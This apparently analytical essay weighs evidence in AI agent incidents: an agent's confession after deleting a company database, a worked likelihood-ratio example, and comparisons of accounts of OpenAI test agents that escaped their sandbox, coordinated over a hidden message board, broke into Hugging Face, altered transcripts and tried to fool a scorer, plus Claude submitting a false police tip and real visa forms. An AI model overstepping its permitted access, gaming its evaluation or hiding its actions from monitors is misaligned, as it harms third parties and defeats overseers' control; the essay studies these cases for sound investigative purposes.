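An investigator can check some of the confession without trusting the agent. The rules are in Cursor's instructions and the project's files, and Crane says the agent's quotations are consistent with them. The transcript should show whether anyone asked for the deletion. Once the investigator has checked those records, the confession adds nothing on either point. The agent also claims it had guessed that the deletion would affect the test version alone, and only the written reasoning in the transcript could support that. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the claim is just a plausible guess about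 what the agent was thinking.

People tend to believe a remorseful confession because admitting to a serious mistake usually has consequences for the person confessing, who may lose a job or go to prison. The agent faced no comparable consequences. Developers train models to give answers that users find helpful, and a user who has just lost a database and asks for an explanation will probably find a frank admission more acceptable than an argument. People also commonly express remorse when they write about such mistakes, so a model trained on human writing has many examples to follow.

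An investigator could test this by giving the same transcript to a different model, telling it that it had run the commands, and asking why. If the second model wrote an equally detailed and remorseful confession, the first model's confession would not be evidence of special knowledge of the event.

Retellings can overstate an agent's remorse. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the agent had apologised, but the text that Crane published contains self-criticism and no apology. Mallett also wrongly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product.

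A confession also directs attention to whoever makes it. The agent wrote nothing about the token that someone had left in a file, or about Railway's decision to carry out such deletions immediately. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. Brinsa also reports a speech in which Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Ferguson's claim is too broad to fit PocketOS, where by Crane's account nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it is still a good reason to ask for the records before accepting that an agent acted alone. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) advises businesses to create separate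 records before the first complaint, because afterwards they may have only the agent's version.

The furniture agent said that it saw the stop order and should have obeyed. The developer might dismiss this as a typical apology, and the retailer might call it an admission. Both should check how the manager worded the question. If the manager wrote, "Why did you keep going after I told you to stop?", the agent could have learned of the order from the question, and its answer is no better evidence than Emily Miller's identification of Adams after a policeman had told her which man to pick.

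## When agreement between accounts counts as evidence

Four people told the jury in Dallas that Randall Adams had been driving the car. Four witnesses would be much better evidence than one if each had seen the driver and described him without help. But a policeman had told Emily Miller which man to pick, and the other three were hardly more reliable.

The writer of an incident report may likewise find that the developer's staff all agree, or that several news articles support the user's account. The writer can use probability theory to work out how much evidence that agreement provides, which is sometimes none.

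### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if one version of events is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the rival version is true. Schubert and Olsson (2013) note in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* that various writers have proposed this ratio as a measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence was equally likely under both versions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

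Odds of 3 to 1 for a version mean that it is three times as probable as its rival, or 75% likely if one of the two must be true. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, tells a reader how to update the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The reader can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying by each ratio in turn, but only if the pieces are independent given each version. This means that if someone already knew which version was true, learning of one piece would not help them predict another.

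### The missing stop order

In the furniture retailer's case, let A be the version in which no stop order reached the agent, and B the version in which one did. Suppose both look equally likely at first. The developer denies that an order arrived, the manager says they sent one, and the developer's log has no record of one. The case and its probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if A | Probability if B | Likelihood ratio |
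|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's denial | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 for A |
| The manager's claim | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 for B |
| An empty log that records 95% of stop orders | 1 | 0.05 | 20 for A |
| An empty log that records 60% of stop orders | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 for A |

The developer's denial is weak evidence for A. The developer would almost certainly deny an order that never arrived, but it would probably also deny one that did, because it might not know about the order or might not want to pay. The manager's claim is stronger evidence, since people seldom say they sent an order when they didn't. It isn't conclusive, because phones sometimes drop messages and the manager could have sent an order that never reached the agent.

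Together, the two statements leave A at 28%. The log then decides the matter. If it records a share *c* of the stop orders that reach the agent, and never records one that didn't, it is certain to be empty under A and has a probability of 1 − *c* of being empty under B. Its ratio is therefore 1/(1 − *c*) for A. With *c* = 0.95, the odds for A are:

1 × 1.58 × ¼ × 20 ≈ 7.9

That makes A about 89% likely. With *c* = 0.6, the odds are:

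1 × 1.58 × ¼ × 2.5 ≈ 0.99

A is now about 50% likely, although both people's accounts and the empty log are unchanged. If a developer publishes an empty log without stating its coverage, readers can't judge how likely A is.

The calculation assumes that nobody deleted an entry. Suppose there were a one-in-ten chance that someone at the developer would have deleted a recorded order. With 95% coverage, the probability of an empty log under B would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The log's likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to about 7, and the probability of A would fall from 89% to 73%.

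The calculation also treats the denial and the log as independent, which they probably aren't. If the developer's spokesperson looked at the log, saw no order and therefore denied that one had arrived, the denial only repeats the log. The denial's ratio should then be 1, which puts A at 83% with the better log and 38% with the worse one.

### Admissions

Suppose the developer had instead admitted that a stop order reached the agent. If the developer must either admit or deny this, the probability of an admission is 0.4 under B and 0.05 under A. The admission therefore favors B by a ratio of 8, while the denial favored A by a ratio of only 1.58. Together with the manager's claim, the admission would make B about 62% likely even if a log with 95% coverage were empty.

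Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest. It is persuasive because a company seldom admits to a failure that didn't happen, but the writer has to know the company's interests. A developer might accept the blame to keep a customer or, like the bandit in *Rashomon*, to avoid a charge it considers worse. If the developer would make a false admission one time in five, the ratio falls from 8 to 2.

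If the model would have written the same apology the next morning whether or not an order had arrived, the apology has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way about whether one did.

### Witnesses who agree independently

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained how several unreliable witnesses can together provide strong evidence. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his passage on "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report alone may do little to confirm the story. But a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several chose the same one.

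Schubert and Olsson use a police line-up to model agreement between witnesses. A reliable witness picks the culprit, and an unreliable one picks at random. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and each witness has a 30% chance of being reliable. If one witness picks a man called Forbes, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 37%. A second independent witness who picks him raises it to 76%, and a third raises it to 94%.

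With a hundred suspects, two witnesses who both name Forbes would raise the probability of his guilt from 1% to 95%. The accusation starts out less plausible than it would with fewer suspects, but it ends up more credible because two random guesses would rarely coincide. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. This reasoning depends on unreliable witnesses guessing at random. If Forbes is the only suspect with a beard and the newspapers have mentioned a bearded man, two unreliable witnesses could easily agree on him.

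Lewis thought that agreement helps only if each witness has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985 and argued that independence was enough. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved Lewis right, at least on the usual definition of independence. If every witness in the line-up guesses at random, each has a ratio of 1, and multiplying those ratios still gives 1. Huemer has since come to doubt that definition. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such proofs don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If the manager and a colleague both remember the same spelling mistake in the stop order, they probably saw the same message, unless one heard about the mistake from the other.

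### One claim in four places

Suppose three news articles now report the manager's claim. If the reporters spoke only to the manager, they would have written the same articles whether or not an order had reached the agent, so each article has a ratio of 1 once the reader has counted the manager's claim.

A reader who mistakes the articles for three more independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 4, will calculate a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 for B instead of 4. With the 95% log, this mistake turns an 89% probability for A into an 89% probability for B.

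Such copies can be hard to recognise when their details differ, as they did in the retellings of Summer Yue's story about her emails. An article adds evidence if the reporter checked the claim, for instance by looking at the sent message on the manager's phone, but that message is then the only new evidence. A developer's press release, its engineer's blog post and its letter to a regulator may likewise all rest on one person's reading of the log.

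### Why a coherent story can be false

Statements can support each other without making the same claim. In an example from Schubert and Olsson, one witness puts John at the scene of a robbery, another says he owns the type of weapon used, and a third says he deposited a large sum in his bank account soon afterwards. Philosophers call statements that fit together like this coherent. Research suggests that jurors rely heavily on coherence, building stories from the evidence and choosing the one that is most coherent and covers the most evidence.

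But coherence doesn't guarantee truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proofs by Bovens and Hartmann and by Olsson that no measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the set of statements that is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three statements. One set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are fairly reliable. A measure based only on how the statements fit together ranks the two sets the same way in both situations, so it must be wrong in one.

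Coherence is still a useful rough guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets of statements were usually more probable. A contradiction is also a good reason to look at the evidence again.

Schubert and Olsson prove that coherence can be a sign of reliability even when all the statements come from one source, but their proof assumes that an unreliable source makes each statement without regard to the others. A developer is unlikely to write its own incident report that way, since it can revise the report until the statements are consistent.

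### Evidence that one party selected

Suppose that a short stretch of the furniture agent's log, chosen at random, would look innocent with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. An innocent-looking stretch would then favor A by a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the developer searches twenty such stretches for one that looks innocent, it will almost certainly find one under either version. The ratio then falls nearly to 1, so the excerpt is very weak evidence for A even though it is genuine.

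The economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models this kind of selection with a salesman who can't lie but can choose what to mention. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer allows for this. Bull and Watson (2018) warn in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* that hard evidence may mislead a court if the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value.

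*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Milgrom's model in the laboratory. Senders saw as many as 50 pieces of evidence and could disclose at most either one or three. Most chose the most favourable pieces, although a minority avoided showing good evidence when the truth was bad. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more to choose from, but they were still too optimistic. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had, which readers of an incident report usually don't.

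Farina and colleagues observe that forcing senders to disclose a fixed number of pieces of evidence does little good when they have many to choose from. If regulators required developers to publish at least one page of the log, the rule would have the same weakness.

Choosing where an excerpt starts is a simpler form of selection. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that has traded privately before opening to investors. The fund can leave out bad early results by showing only its most recent record. Investors don't know when trading began, so they can't rule out a bad start, no matter how long the published record is. The retailer is better placed than those investors if it knows when the manager gave the agent its task, because it can insist on an excerpt that begins then.

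### How to read silence

The developer might release no log at all. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why buyers should treat silence as bad news. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but doesn't have to give a number. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller may as well disclose everything.

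Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about his salesman, provided the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. The argument therefore applies well to a developer that admits it has a complete log but refuses to show it.

Outsiders can infer less from silence when they don't know whether the log exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information that theory predicts they will disclose. In one of his models, a manager may have no information, and one with bad news can pretend to have none. Investors can't tell the two apart, so they can't assume that every silent manager is hiding the worst news.

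Suppose the developer would withhold a log that supports A one time in ten and a log that supports B nine times in ten. If the retailer knows the log exists, the developer's refusal to share it is nine times as likely under B as under A. If there is only an even chance that the log exists, the probability of seeing no log is 0.55 under A and 0.95 under B, so the ratio drops to about 1.7. The retailer can restore most of the argument's strength by showing that there was a log. If the developer had been emailing the retailer a hash every night, those emails would be good evidence that the log existed.

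*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its summary of this research that the cost of disclosure also matters. An innocent developer might refuse to release the log because it would first have to remove other customers' data. A writer should ask why the developer refused before treating the refusal as evidence.

People tend to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should stay silent. Senders showed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they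 saw nothing.

The players came to behave as the theory predicts only when they learned the true number after every round. General figures on how often senders disclosed each number were not enough. Readers of incident reports rarely find out what a withheld log contained, so they have little chance to learn as the players did.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has good figures for how often AI developers deny that a stop order arrived when it did, because outsiders seldom learn the truth in enough cases to estimate a rate. The probabilities assigned to testimony are therefore judgments, and an interested party could choose ones that favor it.

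Coverage is easier to measure. An engineer could send the agent 100 test stop orders and count how many appear in the log. If 95 do, the true coverage is probably between about 89% and 98%. The log's ratio could then be from about 9 to 50, and the probability of A from 78% to 95%. The engineer should send the orders from a phone while the agent is deleting records, because a log that records every message when the system is lightly loaded may miss some under heavy load.

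For testimony, a writer can at least check how wrong a number would have to be to change the answer. With 95% coverage, B becomes more likely than A only if the ratio for the manager's claim is about 32 instead of 4. With 60% coverage, almost any change would affect which is more likely. The writer should also check the starting odds. If someone initially thought B four times as likely as A, the probability of A would still be 66% with the better log, but only 20% with the worse one. A report based on the worse log should leave open whether an order arrived. One based on the better log could cautiously favour the developer, provided that someone else had measured the coverage.

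## Several accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The following events are undisputed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It intended the agents taking the test to work alone and without internet access, but some of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July those agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were its own and said so publicly the next day.

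The test was called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called the flag. A program called the scorer then marks the result. Some tasks are probably impossible, which the test's creators did not intend.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is the victim's account. It describes "an autonomous AI agent system" that got into some internal datasets and obtained several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face worked from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had AI agents read it. Commercial models refused to process real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

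The attack came from a developer's own models, running in a test with reduced safeguards. The company that was attacked didn't know this, and suggested that the source was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without any.

Hugging Face was also an interested party, since its customers would want to know how an intruder could stay for a whole weekend. It listed among its improvements an alert system that now reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that someone responded too slowly that weekend, though the company didn't say so.

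According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a longer technical timeline followed on 27 July. By then Hugging Face knew who the attacker was, but the timeline still describes it as a single agent. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the company as saying it had recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from "the agent's logs on a code sandbox", an isolated environment for running programs. Dubach warns that some data may still have been taken even if the logs Hugging Face reviewed show no large-scale copying.

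### OpenAI's statement and its conference talk

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, a day after connecting its agents to the attack. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release" model among those responsible. It also gave a motive: all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but its wording about the motive was confident after only one day.

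Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) correctly reported that a combination of models was involved, although its headline mentioned only one. On 28 July OpenAI corrected its own description of the "pre-release" model, saying it was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. In the same update, OpenAI said it had contributed to Hugging Face's review. From then on, agreement between the two companies was weaker evidence because their accounts were no longer independent.

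The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two attacks. OpenAI disclosed this on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reconstructs the events from the video of the talk. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in affected its data. A few days later, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials they had found during their investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them.

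The talk also put the start of the incident two months earlier than the statement, which had described an episode during an evaluation. According to Willison, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during training, in an internal service that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages. By the end of May they were using the service to reach the internet, and in early July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI repaired the service and deleted the messages, but on 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages. The attacks on OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

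### OpenAI's report and the missed warnings

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post. OpenAI based the report on its own system logs and on its models' transcripts and chains of thought, including those from earlier training. The report listed events by the minute, starting with a file an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April. OpenAI also described the damage more exactly and reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

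The most important addition was a series of warnings that OpenAI had missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package service had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

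OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff had recognised the board a week earlier, so if OpenAI's statement is true, either nobody told the leaders or they didn't take it in. Under the rule the Texas court applied to Randall Adams's prosecutor, OpenAI knew about the board before it restarted the tests, because those staff did.

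OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) leaves out the June alert, which the technical report includes. But the post admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", where the report has "could have". The report's wording concedes only that an earlier response was possible, not that the lack of one was a mistake.

In both documents, OpenAI claimed that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but it is counterfactual. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident is an easy test for them. Besides, people received the June alert and let the test continue.

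### What METR and Redwood Research added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The report does not cover the earlier training, the later attacks on OpenAI or the company's handling of the incident.

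METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share found the board. But of the 533 that were on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents had organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

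### How METR's evidence changed

METR's researchers began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts selected this way show how the intruders worked, but not how many other agents were involved or what else they were doing. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

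On their second visit, the researchers tested how much their selection of transcripts was missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the agents behind only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Most of the agents' activity was therefore missing from the selection.

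For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. It overlapped with the first set, and together the two contained about 1,300 transcripts.

After the second visit, the researchers were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could see who had written and read each message, and could follow large joint projects over several days. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was the name of the agent that handed out so many assignments. They had taken it for a stage of some project. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though METR saw only small, obvious tests. An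 earlier search for deception had missed these alterations entirely.

METR repeated its check on the new set with another 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. It concluded that agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. This conclusion is slightly optimistic, since one failure in 100 is consistent with a true figure of about 95%. The transcripts had gaps, and METR estimated that they contained a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The check also covered only the main board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

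The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover these in the time available. So METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time and spaced the steps between them evenly. This method assigns the same duration to a command that took an hour as to one that took a second. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a test, and METR found its estimates quite accurate in most cases. They are good enough to show that one project began hours before another, but they aren't reliable for events a few minutes apart.

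### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could and found that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a chart and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, the second agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

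METR warns that its examples may therefore portray the agents too favorably or exaggerate how well they worked together. It also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, although it saw no sign of this. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

Hugging Face also relied on AI agents to read its log, and OpenAI used AI monitors to search its transcripts. Neither published a comparable list of the mistakes its AI made. METR's analysis looks less reliable than theirs, perhaps only because METR was more open about such mistakes.

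### The accounts side by side

| Account | Scale | Motive | Period covered | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | One "agent system", more than 17,000 recorded events | None given | Mainly one weekend | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's statement, 21 July | A combination of models | Finding test solutions | The evaluation, without dates | None mentioned |
| Black Hat talk, 5 August, as Willison reports it | No number of agents | Getting past impossible tasks, at least at first | 7 May to 20 July | The July outage, but not as a missed warning |
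| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | Two models, no number of agents | Finding or stealing test solutions | 20 April to late July | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
| OpenAI's blog post, 26 August | No number of agents | Finding solutions, and satisfying a check on how agents got the flag | May to July | Late May and early July |
| METR, 26 August | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack | Mainly learning how the scorer worked | 26 June to 13 July | Outside its scope |

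The accounts seem to differ most on the number of attackers, which appears to grow from one agent to 700. OpenAI counted models rather than agents, and a single model can run as thousands of agents at once, so "two models" and "700 agents" are both correct. OpenAI's statement, report and blog post never give a number of agents, and neither does Willison's timeline of the talk. The models are also easy to miscount, because the research prototype is called a "pre-release model" in the statement, "Internal Model 1" in the blog post and a "highly-persistent internal model" in METR's report.

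OpenAI's report doesn't say how many agents joined the attack. Readers would want to know whether it was ten or several hundred, and OpenAI could have estimated the number from its transcripts. OpenAI is unlikely to have been hiding the figure, since it reviewed METR's report before publication and had the right to remove non-public information. METR's figure of 700 is also inexact, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the counting and included agents that had only taken preparatory steps, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials.

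### Which differences are contradictions

Some of the conflicts can be reconciled. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR says that an agent established the main board at about 23:00. METR adds that the agent had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write there, and had made some test entries before it asked anyone for help. That puts the discovery at about 16:00, so the two accounts agree if OpenAI was timing the first entry and METR the first message.

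The two counts of leaked credentials are harder to reconcile. Both reports describe an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July and shared them on the board, but OpenAI counts 14 and METR two. OpenAI is probably right, since it had more records and no obvious reason to exaggerate, while METR often had to rely on summaries by its analysis agents. Checking the agent's message on the board should settle the question.

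The two accounts conflict more seriously over the altered transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found alterations in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both would be true if the graders and monitors used a separate record that the agents never reached, but METR assumed that a grader would read the same kind of transcript it had read. Or OpenAI may have meant only changes to earlier entries, and METR didn't see any of those succeed either. OpenAI had METR's draft for a week before both reports came out, so it had time to explain. Someone with access could compare an altered transcript with what a monitor would have received from the same run.

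Other differences are omissions. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the stoppage. The company's records would probably show whether someone at OpenAI stopped the agents or a machine failed. The cause matters because the attack lost most of its strength that night.

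The accounts also differ in their examples. In the blog post, OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". METR also mentions a refusal, but it reports figures showing that refusals were rare. OpenAI's quotations are presumably genuine, but without a count readers can't tell whether half the agents refused or only a few.

Hugging Face's account was different again because it had different records. Its disclosure described separating real damage from "decoy activity", a term that implies the intruder was trying to mislead the company's staff. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to escape human notice. Some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts or the work of agents getting in each other's way, which could look much like deliberate decoys in a list of commands.

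### Two versions of the motive

The four accounts in *Rashomon* also start from the same events but differ on why people acted as they did. The accounts of this incident disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's July statement and its technical report say the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

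METR's explanation begins with the agents' mistake about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

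OpenAI's blog post gives nearly the same explanation. It says that most agents already had the right flag and that many carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. On this point the blog post is closer to METR's account than to the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

METR's evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled every reason it found. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' runs for 89, so at least 86 had both. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it notes that an agent's interest in other runs might be due to what they could reveal about the scorer.

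So the two motives are compatible, unlike the sword and the dagger in the film. Most of the agents seem to have had both, and the accounts differ over which was more important. This matters because hiding the solutions better might have prevented the attack if the agents were after solutions, but would have made little difference if they already had their flags and wanted to get past the scorer.

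OpenAI's first version was also more comfortable for the company, since a model too eager to solve a test sounds less worrying than one that wants to deceive its examiner. Haste explains that version at least as well as self-interest does, because OpenAI itself published the less comfortable one five weeks later. The missed warnings are a better parallel to the bandit in Rashomon, who readily admits to the killing but not to cowardice. OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at once, but acknowledged only in August that it should have reacted sooner. Its security staff had known about the July outage from the start, though on 21 July they may not yet have understood how it was connected to the attack.

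Readers of METR's report get the agents' motives secondhand, as viewers of Rashomon get most of the testimony. The agents wrote down their reasons, GPT-5.6 Sol sorted them into categories, and METR summarised the result. The stated reasons may not be what drove the agents' actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have misclassified them. Having people classify a sample of the 100 transcripts without seeing its labels could at least test for misclassification.

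## Who investigates when the developer's conduct is in question

OpenAI holds the 100 transcripts, so anyone who wanted to check GPT-5.6 Sol's labels against them would need OpenAI's permission. It also employs the staff who recognised the message board in June and let the test continue. The Dallas prosecutors similarly controlled their file on Randall Adams, and Errol Morris read it only because the district attorney let him.

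Investigations differ in how much they rely on the company. Anthropic investigated and wrote up its own incidents in autumn 2026. OpenAI invited METR to its offices. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, used the public records of a German wiki to investigate OpenAI's agents, without asking the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can demand records by law.

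| Investigation | Who sets the questions | Who holds the records | Who can compel answers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, and whoever received the forms Claude sent | Anthropic, from its own staff | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI jointly, for a period OpenAI chose | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI can redact |
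| Nightingale on the wiki | Nightingale | The wiki, in public, and OpenAI for the rest | Nobody | Nightingale |
| NTSB on an accident | The NTSB | Companies, until the NTSB collects them | The NTSB, by subpoena | The NTSB |

### Anthropic's report on itself

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real, unsolved homicide. Anthropic had been testing the model by having it invent and perform small tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), but the page contained no description of a suspect.

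A spam filter caught the tip, and the police never investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nobody at the police department or Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on data.

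Claude had also sent forms to the State Department. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that a model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one.

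The tip is a good argument for letting developers report on themselves. It included no name or contact details, so the police could hardly have traced it to a language model even if they had read it. Only Anthropic had the log connecting the tip to the model, and an outside investigator would have had no reason to look.

Self-reporting can also be quick, since nobody has to negotiate access, but only once the developer has looked for the problem. Anthropic published its report 11 days after finding the tip, but it had taken 72 days to find it, and the visa application from May had gone unnoticed for longer. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

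Supporters of self-reporting also argue that companies will be more candid if they don't expect punishment. American aviation has worked partly on this principle since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents, and it covers people who have little to gain from publicity. But a company that publishes its own report is also addressing customers and investors, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing later in October.

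Even so, some of what the developer published was against its interests. It had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", a gap it could have left out while blaming the model.

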